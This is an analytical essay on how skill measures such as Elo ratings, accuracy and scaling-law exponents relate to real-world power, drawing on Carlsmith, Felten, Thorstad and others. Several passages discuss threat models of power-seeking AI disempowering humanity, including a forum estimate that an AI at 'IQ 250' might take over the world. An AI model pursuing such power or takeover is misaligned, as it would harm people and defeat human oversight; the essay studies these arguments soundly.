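# How skill measures such as Elo and accuracy translate into real-world power

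## The question, and what Elo ratings and accuracy scores measure

A skill measure is a number for how well a person or machine performs. Chess players have Elo ratings, forecasters have accuracy scores, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software have the percentage of test problems they solve. These numbers do not measure any part of power, which here means the combination of resources (the money, computing power, equipment and labour that an agent can direct), influence (the ability to change what other people believe or do) and control (the ability to settle an outcome even when others resist). Arguments about the dangers of AI often infer that some future AI would hold great power because it will far exceed humans on measures of skill, but that inference needs a separate argument to support it.

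### Where the inference does its work

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) presents an argument with six premises. The first is that certain AI systems will become feasible by 2070, and the argument ends with humanity permanently disempowered, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

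Carlsmith's argument moves from skill to power in its first premise. The systems that worry him have "advanced capability", meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that, when done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The systems must also make plans and understand what power would do for them, but those conditions concern how they use the skill, not how valuable it is.

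By Carlsmith's definition, a system qualifies only if its skills grant power. Beating everyone at chess is not enough, because chess does not grant power. Carlsmith deliberately left open which tasks count and how far above humans a system has to be at them. He conceded that the standard is imprecise, that it includes some systems that might not be threatening even in aggregate, and that the link between task performance and real-world power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. He doubted that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

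At least one later restatement of the premise is looser. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) states it as the claim that some AI systems will perform many important tasks at or above human level. "Important" replaces "grant significant power", and a reader can assume without noticing that important tasks grant such power.

In Carlsmith's account, the success of an AI system's bid for power depends on both its capability and the strength of the opposition, which may have AI tools of its own. A system that outperforms the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not necessarily outperform the best human collectives using the best technology. Carlsmith also qualified the popular comparison in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. He pointed out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much cleverer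 than them.

The inference is easier to test in pieces:

score → outcome of one task or contest → resources → influence or control

A chess professional's rating predicts how many points the player will score against a given opponent. Points win tournaments, which pay whatever the organisers have put up. The player can spend prize money on staff or advertising, which may or may not change what other people do. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, has questioned this last link. How much each step yields depends on facts that the rating leaves out, such as the size of the prize fund. Some routes are shorter (a gifted speaker can gain influence without first getting rich), but the skill still has to be converted into influence.

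Chess engines, the programs that play chess, show that superhuman skill at a task can bring little real-world power. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, discussed them in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. A reader asked why it was not explosive that people could now make unlimited copies of superhuman chess players. Felten replied that nobody was making them in such numbers, that it was unclear why anyone would want to, and that doing so would make very little difference to human existence.

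### What arithmetic a score allows

An ordinal scale gives only an order. You can't tell from the finishing places in a race whether the winner was ahead by a metre or a lap. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On a ratio scale, zero means none, so ratios are meaningful too, as with money, where $200 is twice as much as $100.

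Money, computing power and working hours are measured on ratio scales, but many skill measures are not, which is the first obstacle to converting between them. Without a ratio scale, "twice the rating" has no meaning, so it can't be equated with twice the money.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess officials adopted and that now bears his name. It fixes ratings so that the difference between two of them predicts the expected score between the players, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player should expect this share of the points:

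E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players have *d* = 0, and each expects half the points. With a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the stronger player expects 1/1.56, or 64%. With a 400-point lead, the power of ten is 0.1, so the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or 91%, which is ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a 700-point lead, that ratio rises to 56 to 1 and the expected share to 98.3%. A world-class human rated 2800 and a program rated 3500 are about that far apart, if both ratings are on the same scale.

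The first step, from rating to game results, is therefore already nonlinear. A player who gains 100 rating points on an equal opponent can expect to score 14 more points per hundred games, while a player who already leads by 600 can expect only a little over one more from the same gain.

An equivalent form of the system puts skill on a ratio scale. In a model published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, a player with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability a/(a+b). Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, state that the Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength. The ratio b/a is therefore 10^(−d/400), and substituting it into a/(a+b) = 1/(1 + b/a) gives Elo's formula. With draws, the formula gives an expected score instead of a probability. A step of 100 Elo points multiplies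 strength by 1.78, and a step of 400 multiplies it by ten. Since the two forms make identical predictions, game results cannot be used to determine which represents skill more truly, and people dispute whether steady growth in Elo really amounts to exponential growth.

Both forms assume that one number per player is enough to predict results. If Ann scores three points for every one Bob scores against her, and Bob does the same against Carol, then Ann should score nine for every one Carol scores against her. If playing styles matter so much that Carol beats Ann, no set of ratings fits all three results.

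The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating changes no prediction. A rating has meaning inside a pool of players who have met one another, directly or through common opponents, and under the conditions in which they played. For example, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random Chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, and at 3829 in a related variant, Chess324. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), another testing group's list, puts it at 3612. The figures differ because they come from different pools, with different starting positions and time limits. Even the order at the top can change. The engine Reckless leads Stockfish 18 by 8 points on the first list and trails it by 7 on the second, though these gaps are about as small as the margins of error. Stockfish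 beat Reckless in this year's engine championship final (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

A pool also has to contain opponents who sometimes win or draw against the player being rated. The formula reaches 100% only when *d* is infinite, so the usual performance rating is undefined for a player who wins every game or loses every game, as Ismail (2023) points out. Ismail proposes a fix and mentions the evaluation of language models as one use for it. Games against humans alone could not establish that an AI is thousands of points above them, because leads of 2,000 and 3,000 points would both look like an unbroken run of wins. Testers would need a series of players with ratings in between.

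### What draws do to a rating

A player can score 64% over a hundred games with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Both results correspond to an Elo gap of 100 points, but in the second case the weaker side never wins and usually draws. This difference matters greatly in a contest over something that the winner keeps for good.

The best chess engines draw nearly all their games against each other. In *HERT book is drawish*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a tester found that Stockfish 11 drew 71% of its games against itself. The much stronger Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% of its games against itself from the same set of openings. In the top division of one engine tournament in June 2025, about 93% of games were draws, according to a tester who writes as Modern Times (2025), in *COMPLETED*. Such a high draw rate limits how far apart the engines' ratings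 can be. If one of two engines drew 93 games out of 100 and won the other seven, it would score 53.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 24 Elo points.

Organisers respond by starting games from openings that favour one side and having each engine play both sides in turn. When Modern Times reran the division this way, draws fell to 424 of 728 games, with White winning 303 and Black one. If the opening favours one side too strongly, each engine wins whenever it has that side, as the African Chess Confederation explains in its report on an earlier engine final. The choice of openings also affects ratings. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that a new top engine will get a much higher rating if many of its games start from unbalanced positions.

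The way draws are counted can nearly double the Elo gap calculated from the same games. Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). Counting each draw as half a win gives Stockfish a score of 57.5% and a lead of 53 Elo points. Some testers prefer to ignore draws, a method that *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* discusses under the name WILO. Stockfish won 63% of the decisive games, so this method gives it a lead of 94 points.

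### Accuracy, errors and odds

Many tasks have no opponent, and for these the usual measure of skill is accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. The error rate is one minus accuracy. The odds of success are accuracy divided by the error rate, so 75% accuracy means odds of 3 to 1.

A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors, from two in a hundred to one, and raises the odds of a correct answer from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1. A rise from 50% to 51% is also one percentage point, but it only cuts errors from 50 in a hundred to 49 and barely moves the odds from even. A reader of Felten's post asked whether a pupil who gets 75% on a school test is 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 50%. The higher-scoring pupil has one and a half times as many right answers, half as many wrong ones, and three times the odds of a right answer. The marks alone are not enough to determine which of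 these ratios, if any, measures the difference in skill.

The value of a gain in accuracy depends on how answers turn into results. If every question stands alone and each right answer earns a dollar, rises from 50% to 51% and from 98% to 99% both add one dollar per hundred questions, even though the second halves the error rate. The gains differ if a job takes 50 steps and any error ruins it. If errors are independent, the job succeeds 36% of the time at 98% accuracy per step (0.98^50) and 61% of the time at 99%. A rise from 50% to 51% per step makes almost no difference, because the job practically never succeeds at either level.

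Accuracy depends on the set of questions, much as a rating depends on the pool of players. The same system may score 98% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. In the comments under his post, Felten defended error rates as a clear, natural measure for tasks such as image recognition. The reader with the school-test puzzle was replying to him, and added that progress on such tests tends to slow near the top because only the hard cases remain. Percent correct cannot exceed 100, and a test whose answer key is wrong on one question in a hundred stops being informative at about 99%.

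### Performance ceilings

A score of 100% may mark the limit of the test rather than of the activity it measures. Some activities do have a performance ceiling, which is the best result any agent could reach, however skilled.

Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling. A game lasts at most nine moves, two careful players always draw, and an attentive child can learn to be careful. After that, no opponent can beat the child, however intelligent the opponent is. Yet even in this game, perfect players can have different ratings. Opening in the centre and opening in a corner are both perfect moves, because neither lets the opponent force a win. But a beginner has four safe replies out of eight to the centre opening and only one to the corner opening. A perfect player who sets traps will therefore win more games against beginners than one who does not, and will end up with a higher rating.

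Neumann and Gros found a limit to how far Elo could rise in Connect Four, a game that computers have completely solved. They trained neural networks of many sizes with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself, and rated 1,326 of the resulting players against one another. Elo rose by a steady amount each time the network grew by a given factor, then stopped rising. To check that the players had reached the game's limit and that training wasn't at fault, they matched them against a perfect solver. The largest networks were within 10 Elo points of it.

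Nobody has solved chess, so a perfect player's rating can only be estimated by argument. Felten imagined a player, Alice, who picks a less than optimal move 1% of the time. If each side makes 50 moves in a game, she errs about once every two games. Against an opponent who never errs, she averages half the points in her error-free games and at worst loses all the others. Felten took half her games to be error-free, so she scores at least 25% of the points, which puts the perfect player no more than about 200 Elo points above her.

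His rounding was on the cautious side. If errors strike independently, 0.99 to the 50th power, or 61%, of Alice's games contain none. She scores at least 30%, and the gap is at most about 145 points. The same calculation for other error rates shows how quickly the room above a player closes:

| Errors per move | Error-free games (50 moves) | Lowest possible score against perfect play | Largest possible Elo gap |
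|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 559 |
| 2% | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 1% | 61% | 30% | 145 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 |

The weak point is the error rate, which depends on the positions a player faces. A perfect opponent who knew Alice's habits could steer the game toward positions where she makes mistakes, and her 1% error rate against ordinary opponents would no longer apply.

To turn "close to perfect" into a rating, Felten relied on Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. Regan judges players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, found a smooth correspondence between move quality, as chess engines judge it, and Elo. A year later Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fitted a straight line to it:

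rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

The average error is the value a player gives away per move, in pawns, with errors in lopsided positions counting for less. It is 0.057 for players rated 2700 and 0.088 for players rated 2200. At zero error, the line fitted to ratings and errors gives 3571, which is the source of the often-repeated estimate that perfect play has a rating just under 3600. Regan also calculated that if a 2800 player can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, the player scores 1%, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points and puts perfect play at 3598. The two estimates are close, but the first extends the line almost 900 points beyond the players used to fit it, and the second depends on a guess about how often the 2800 player would draw.

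When Felten wrote, Stockfish was at around 3400 on his graph and AlphaZero perhaps at 3500. Engines were gaining 50 points a year, and he expected progress to flatten within a few years. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Leela Chess Zero became the first program past 3600 on this long-running Swedish list, with 3610 after 297 games. Stockfish's developers have since announced gains over the previous version of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, the 2026 release.

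So 3600 is now only of historical interest. Whether the forecast of a flattening failed is harder to judge, because it depends on the openings. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Testing depend largely on good Openings* put progress from balanced openings at about 2 points a year on one list, where the top engine had 3540, and doubted that any engine would ever reach 3600 there. That is very nearly the flat line that Felten predicted. From unbalanced openings, the same contributor saw no obvious limit and mentioned 5000 or 6000. Two superb engines can be at most 192 points apart in direct play from such openings, because at best the stronger one wins every game with the favoured side and draws every game with the other, scoring 75%. A rating list can still span a wider range, because a third engine can be up to 192 points above the stronger of those two, and so on. Ratings must have some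 upper limit, since no engine can outplay a perfect player, but nobody knows how high it is.

Regan also no longer gives a single figure. His teaching notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), give 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. They start from a different idea, that of a "top-class" player, who can expect at least 25% of the points against every possible opponent. Regan finds it plausible that the best engines already qualify at slow time limits, provided they vary their moves slightly so that nobody can prepare a trap. If so, no player can ever be more than 200 points above Stockfish 17, which puts the limit in the 3800s at most. The two releases since then have gained as much as 90 of those points, if the gains in the developers' tests carry over.

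The move-quality method has been worse at finding the ceiling. The straight line reaches zero error at 3193 when fitted to games from the second half of 2024, and above 4600 when fitted to online blitz games. Engines passed 3193 long ago. Regan's explanation is that the engine analysis behind his data has a strength of about 3100 to 3200, so estimates above 3100 need support from elsewhere.

A perfect chess player rated anywhere between 3500 and 4000 would be 700 to 1,200 points stronger than a 2800-rated human, who could hope for between one draw in 29 games and one draw in 500. The ceiling of chess therefore limits what one engine can gain over another far more than what an engine can gain over a person. Carlsmith distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable", and the gap between them varies by activity. Noughts and crosses has no gap, while the gap in chess is large enough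 to make the best human's chances negligible.

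## Whether skill should be measured on a logarithmic scale

Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths predict the same game results, but progress looks different on each scale. If a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly while its Bradley–Terry strength grows exponentially. People who disagree about whether AI progress is steady or explosive are sometimes looking at the same data on different scales.

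### Felten's straight line

In January 2018 Felten published a graph of computer chess ratings on the Princeton CITP blog. The ratings rose in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power grew exponentially over that period and algorithms improved at a similar pace. He read this as diminishing returns, with exponential growth in the inputs producing only linear growth in playing skill.

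Felten was arguing against the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a better machine still, and that human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Felten reasoned that if designing machines were like playing chess, a machine of intelligence *I* would improve at a rate proportional to log *I*. Its intelligence after time *t* would then be roughly proportional to *t* log *t*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know it, and he put the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion.

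Critics answered that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in quality. In his reply, also for Princeton CITP, Felten accepted the mathematics. Exponentiating Elo gives a rating he called ExpElo, which is Bradley–Terry strength if the right base is used. But he pointed out that exponentiating turns any linear trend into an exponential one, and taking logarithms does the reverse, so the choice depends on which scale is the natural measure of intelligence at the task. He chose Elo for chess because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

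That history shows that nobody chose Elo to make AI progress look slow, but it doesn't show that equal steps in Elo are equal amounts of anything else. Earthquake magnitude is also logarithmic, and a magnitude 8 earthquake releases about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 7. A 200-point class does have a constant meaning, since a player at any level can expect to score 76% of the points against someone one class below. But Bradley–Terry strength expresses the same fact as a constant ratio, with the stronger player scoring 3.2 points for each one conceded. Which scale is more natural depends on what the rating is for.

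Felten's other example is stronger. He wrote that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, while its effect on human life had been gradual. Each doubling helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but health has improved more like a savings account at 1% interest. Exponentiating life expectancy can't answer this example, because years are the natural unit for the length of a life.

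### What ten times the computing power has bought

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on five fields where performance depends heavily on computers. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure | Change per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
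|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo | +246 | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | −0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The last two rows are weak evidence. Five data points are very few, and BP was the only one of four oil companies whose data the researchers judged usable. They also calculated BP's 43-point gain after removing a strong downward trend, which occurs because companies take the easiest oil first.

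The chess figure reflects better algorithms as well as faster hardware, since the programs date from 1957 to 2019 and both improved over that period. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program running on a 1994 desktop processor would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. But the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, had planned on about 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed, which is close to 242.

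A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies Bradley–Terry strength by 10^(242/400), or about 4. Since ten to the power 0.6 is also about 4, the same chess data fit this rule:

strength ∝ (computing power)^0.6

Economic theory usually assumes that output is a power of each input. Thompson and colleagues present their result as a departure from this assumption, because they found that linear gains needed exponential inputs. For chess and Go, though, the departure exists only on the Elo scale, since the programs do follow such a power law on the strength scale.

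The researchers also fitted power laws directly to the raw scores and got an exponent of 0.05 for chess. That number means little, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. An exponent of 0.05 implies that ten times the computing power raises a 2000-rated program to about 2244. If everyone's rating were 1,000 points higher, the same improvement would be from 3000 to about 3244, and the exponent would be 0.034.

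The error of a temperature forecast, measured in degrees, can't be relabelled so freely, because a degree has a meaning that doesn't depend on the forecasts and zero error means a perfect forecast. Anyone can compute the exponential of the error, but a farmer deciding whether to harvest before a frost would have to convert it back to degrees.

Even so, the straight line can't continue forever. The three-day error was 3.0 degrees in 2017. If each tenfold increase removed another third of a degree, nine more would bring the error almost to zero, and one more after that would make it negative. In the power-law version, each tenfold increase removes about 8% of the remaining error. This fits the past almost as well, explaining 92% of the variation, but leaves an error of 1.4 degrees after nine tenfold increases.

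A fixed unit also does not measure how much an improvement is worth. One estimate that the researchers cite values weather forecasts at $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, but making a forecast a third of a degree more accurate may matter a great deal to a fruit grower on a night near freezing and not at all on a warm afternoon.

### Players trained from scratch

Historical records mix the effects of hardware with many other influences. Andy Jones avoided this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training AlphaZero players for Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope was the same for every board size. Jones also found that training compute and compute used during play could replace each other at a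 predictable rate.

Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game whose board has rotating quarters. In both games, strength grew as the 0.55 power of training compute, so a tenfold increase in compute added 220 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute could expect 59% of the points. When they applied their method to Jones's Hex data, they got an exponent of about 1.3. At that rate, a tenfold increase adds 520 Elo points, and a player with twice the compute can expect to win 71% of the games. They could not explain the difference, which may come from the games themselves or from Jones making the neural networks deeper as well as wider.

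The relationship between computing power and skill differs even among simple board games. In Connect Four the trend also stopped at perfect play, so none of these exponents can be used to forecast skill beyond a game's performance ceiling.

The exponents also show how much Felten's model of self-improvement depends on the scale. In his model, a machine with intelligence *I* improves at a rate of log *I*, by analogy with Elo. If the rate follows Bradley–Terry strength instead, the chess exponent gives a rate of *I*^0.6. Intelligence then grows as *t*^2.5, and doubling the time multiplies it by 5.7 instead of a little over two. With the Hex exponent of 1.3, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Board games give no reason to prefer any of these three outcomes. A measurement of how much faster a better AI system makes AI research would help.

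### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses the results of Thompson and colleagues to argue against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that on almost any metric, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

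He foresaw the objection that these metrics track intelligence imperfectly, and replied that his opponents should then supply metrics that do show consistent exponential growth. He knew of no plausible ones. He also argued that because the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, anyone who thinks intelligence is proportional to hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

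Bradley–Terry strength technically meets Thorstad's challenge, using his own chess and Go data, but he could fairly call it a relabelling. Time horizon is harder to dismiss because it is measured in skilled-human working time, which employers pay for. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put its doubling time at about 3.6 months in a November 2026 report on the skills that AI models need for AI research. That is the exponential growth Thorstad asked for, though largely on software tasks. The measure doesn't show whether a ten-hour task takes ten times the intelligence of a one-hour task.

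The best reply to Thorstad is to count research labour, which requires no scale of intelligence. Suppose that each doubling of AI efficiency takes 40% more research than the last, but also lets AI systems do twice as much research on the same computers. The next doubling then takes 1.4/2, or 70%, of the time the last one took, and progress accelerates. If each doubling instead needed three times as much research as the last, it would take 50% longer, and progress would slow. Returns diminish in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress accelerates. A very large amount of ordinary research would be enough for acceleration, without any system being a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

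Thorstad accepts that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity. His partial answer is that he expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. New chip factories, mines and power supplies, for example, take time to build. This is a better objection than the one based on chess data, because it concerns the speed of research itself, which people can measure.

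Language models show that a power law can grow as slowly as a logarithm. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which follows a power law, falling as computing power increases. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. This accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of computing power, so doubling it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. But loss and its reciprocal are both poor guides to a model's usefulness.

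In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects an intelligence explosion, tried to settle the question with evidence from human evolution. He first set out the opposing view that if work *w* on self-improvement yields only log *w*, reinvesting the gains is nearly useless. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908. Adding that 6.908 to the original 1,000 raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.

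He then argued that human ancestors didn't face such returns. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times, and the later steps of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Brains also grew as their "algorithms" improved, which suggests that extra thinking remained worth the energy it used.

The evidence counts against the view that every useful gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But it doesn't give an exponent for how intelligence scales with hardware, as Yudkowsky admitted, because better algorithms probably account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He also took seriously the possibility that much of the human advantage came from language, a one-time gain that let people accumulate knowledge. Landing on the Moon took a large population that could write things down, so it is a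 poor measure of what one larger brain can do.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute

Some people treat the logarithmic pattern seen in chess as a general law. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two memory upgrades. The author added half a megabyte to a home computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to a much later one. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times as large, but the two felt about equally useful because each doubled the machine's memory. Programs had also grown to fill the space available, so the comparison reflects changes in software as much as the value of memory.

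A 2026 forum argument quantifies the rule at about 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. As it grows, an AI system's chance of solving a given kind of task follows an S-shaped curve, typically rising from under 10% to over 90% within about one tenfold increase. The chance of answering an IQ test question correctly follows a similar curve across people of increasing ability, rising from 10% to 90% over roughly 50 IQ points. The estimate comes from setting the widths of the two curves equal.

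On this scale, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 tenfold increases in effective compute, and physical limits might well prevent that. But an AI might be able to take over the world at IQ 250. As with Elo, an advantage depends on the difference between two scores, and a mind 100 points above its opponent could usually win any conflict in which it chose the terms. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, so a 100-point lead takes two years to build up.

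A commenter objected that benchmark design produces the curves. Designers don't release tests that AI systems have already mastered, they make tests hard enough to last a while, and progress on any fixed test has to slow as the score nears 100%. On this view, the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. A reply argued that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only on a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes that axis the simplest way to describe them.

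The reply is a good reason to draw the graph with a logarithmic axis, but it does not justify the exchange rate between compute and IQ. If designers mixed easier and harder questions in each test, the AI curves would widen, and a tenfold increase in compute would correspond to fewer IQ points, even though no AI system had changed. On one set of unpublished IQ questions, AI systems have gained only 15 to 20 points a year, although their uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses probably lowers that figure. IQ also ranks a person within a population, with 15 points to a standard deviation, so the top scorer among eight billion people would be at about 195. A figure such as 300 therefore needs some other definition, and choosing that definition again means choosing a scale.

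### When a gap in skill closes

These arguments don't establish how much a difference in skill is worth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) approaches this through competition, asking whether a developer on a constant budget eventually catches up with a frontier developer whose spending on computing grows exponentially. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms increase effective compute for both, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

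The answer depends on how performance rises with compute. Let P(C) be the performance that a developer gets from effective compute C. The researchers assume that P is smooth and never falls, since a developer can always keep the older, better model. If both developers start from C₀, and their compute grows by factors of *a* and *b* a year, the gap closes when

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

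for every starting point and every *b* > *a* > 1. They call such a measure "meek", after the biblical line that the meek shall inherit the earth. All other measures are "mighty". On a mighty measure the gap may grow for ever or merely settle at some fixed size.

The paper's first theorem is that every bounded measure, meaning one with a fixed maximum such as percent correct, is meek. Performance never falls as compute grows and can't pass the maximum, so it approaches some highest level. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both approach that same level and the difference between them shrinks to zero.

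For unbounded measures the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The gap closes if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

provided that the slope of P against log log C eventually stops switching between rising and falling. The double logarithm appears because of the way exponential growth behaves. The logarithm of b^t · C₀ is *t* log *b* + log C₀, which still pulls steadily away from *t* log *a* + log C₀. But the ratio of the two expressions settles at log *b* / log *a*. A second logarithm turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so a measure that grows exactly as log log C keeps a constant gap. Anything that grows more slowly lets the gap close.

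Hardly any unbounded measure in common use grows as slowly as log log C, where C is effective compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year on a constant budget and 11.4-fold a year at the frontier. With natural logarithms, the permanent gap in log log C between developers growing at these two rates would be 0.6. A developer starting at 10^26 operations would have to reach about 10^47 to raise its log log C by 0.6.

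The theorem bears on Felten's dispute because Elo grows as log C and Bradley–Terry strength grows as a power of C, both faster than log log C. As long as those trends last, the frontier developer's lead never closes on either scale. Whether the lead closes therefore doesn't depend on taking the logarithm, but it does depend on whether the measure has a maximum.

Win rates have one. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry strength can rise without limit against a fixed opponent in a game without draws, while the win rate can only approach 100%. In chess against humans the gap has already closed, because a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. Their growth rates can be combined with the 242 Elo points per tenfold increase to show both effects at once. Suppose that two developers start with engines exactly as strong as the best human, and ignore the performance ceiling:

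| Years | Constant budget: score against the human | Growing budget: score against the human | Elo gap between the engines | Growing budget's score against constant budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 81% | 115 | 66% |
| 2 | 83% | 95% | 231 | 79% |
| 5 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 577 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 1,155 | 99.9% |

After ten years, either engine easily beats the human, so a customer who wants only that has no reason to pay for the expensive one, even though it wins nearly every point in a match against the other engine. Real chess has a ceiling on skill, so the Elo gap between the engines would eventually close too.

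Accuracy on a fixed test also has a maximum, so the gap closes there too. Fogelson and colleagues also consider the number of nines in a system's reliability, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. This number has no maximum, and under standard scaling laws it grows in proportion to log C, so the frontier developer's lead widens. Each halving of the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

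Two software engineers who use AI illustrate the choice of scale. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks, a goal bounded at zero mistakes. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable failure rate. The length of task it can complete at that rate has no maximum and is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step.

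The researchers projected both aims from one METR trend, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier's projected lead in success on one-hour tasks falls from about 33 percentage points in early 2027 to under one point in early 2035, while its lead in time horizon grows from about ten hours to more than 150,000 hours. The researchers call these figures stylised estimates. The trend they used, a doubling every seven months, is already much slower than METR's latest, but the contrast between the two measures does not depend on the exact pace.

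Catching up in the long run can also take a long time. On a bounded measure, the gap usually widens before it closes, as in the first year of the chess example, and a developer may do a great deal with a temporary lead. The theorems also assume that better algorithms reach everyone. If frontier developers keep their discoveries secret, the others catch up more slowly, though they still catch up on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared. How a skill measure changes with an input has to be established from evidence. Elo has no built-in maximum, but in Jones's experiments it levelled off as players used more computing power during play, so the gap closes for that input.

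### What an extra unit of skill buys

The right scale for a skill depends on how the person using it benefits from it. For someone who only needs a chess engine to beat human champions, extra Elo points have no value beyond a certain level. Elo is a sensible unit of value for an engine developer who keeps meeting rivals of equal strength, because 50 more points raise the expected score from 50% to 57% whether the rivals are rated 2500 or 3500.

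When many players compete, Bradley–Terry strength can be a better unit than Elo. Fogelson and colleagues credit the philosopher Toby Ord with an interpretation in which each player holds lottery tickets in proportion to strength, and one draw picks the winner. Extended to a thousand equal players competing for one prize, this interpretation gives each a 0.1% chance. A player who gains 242 Elo points holds four tickets instead of one, and the chance rises to 0.4%. In this case, ten times the computing power yields about four times the expected prize money. But a player who already has a 90% chance rises only to 97% with four times the tickets, because the prize has a maximum. In forecasting, a logarithmic score is directly linked to the growth of a bettor's wealth.

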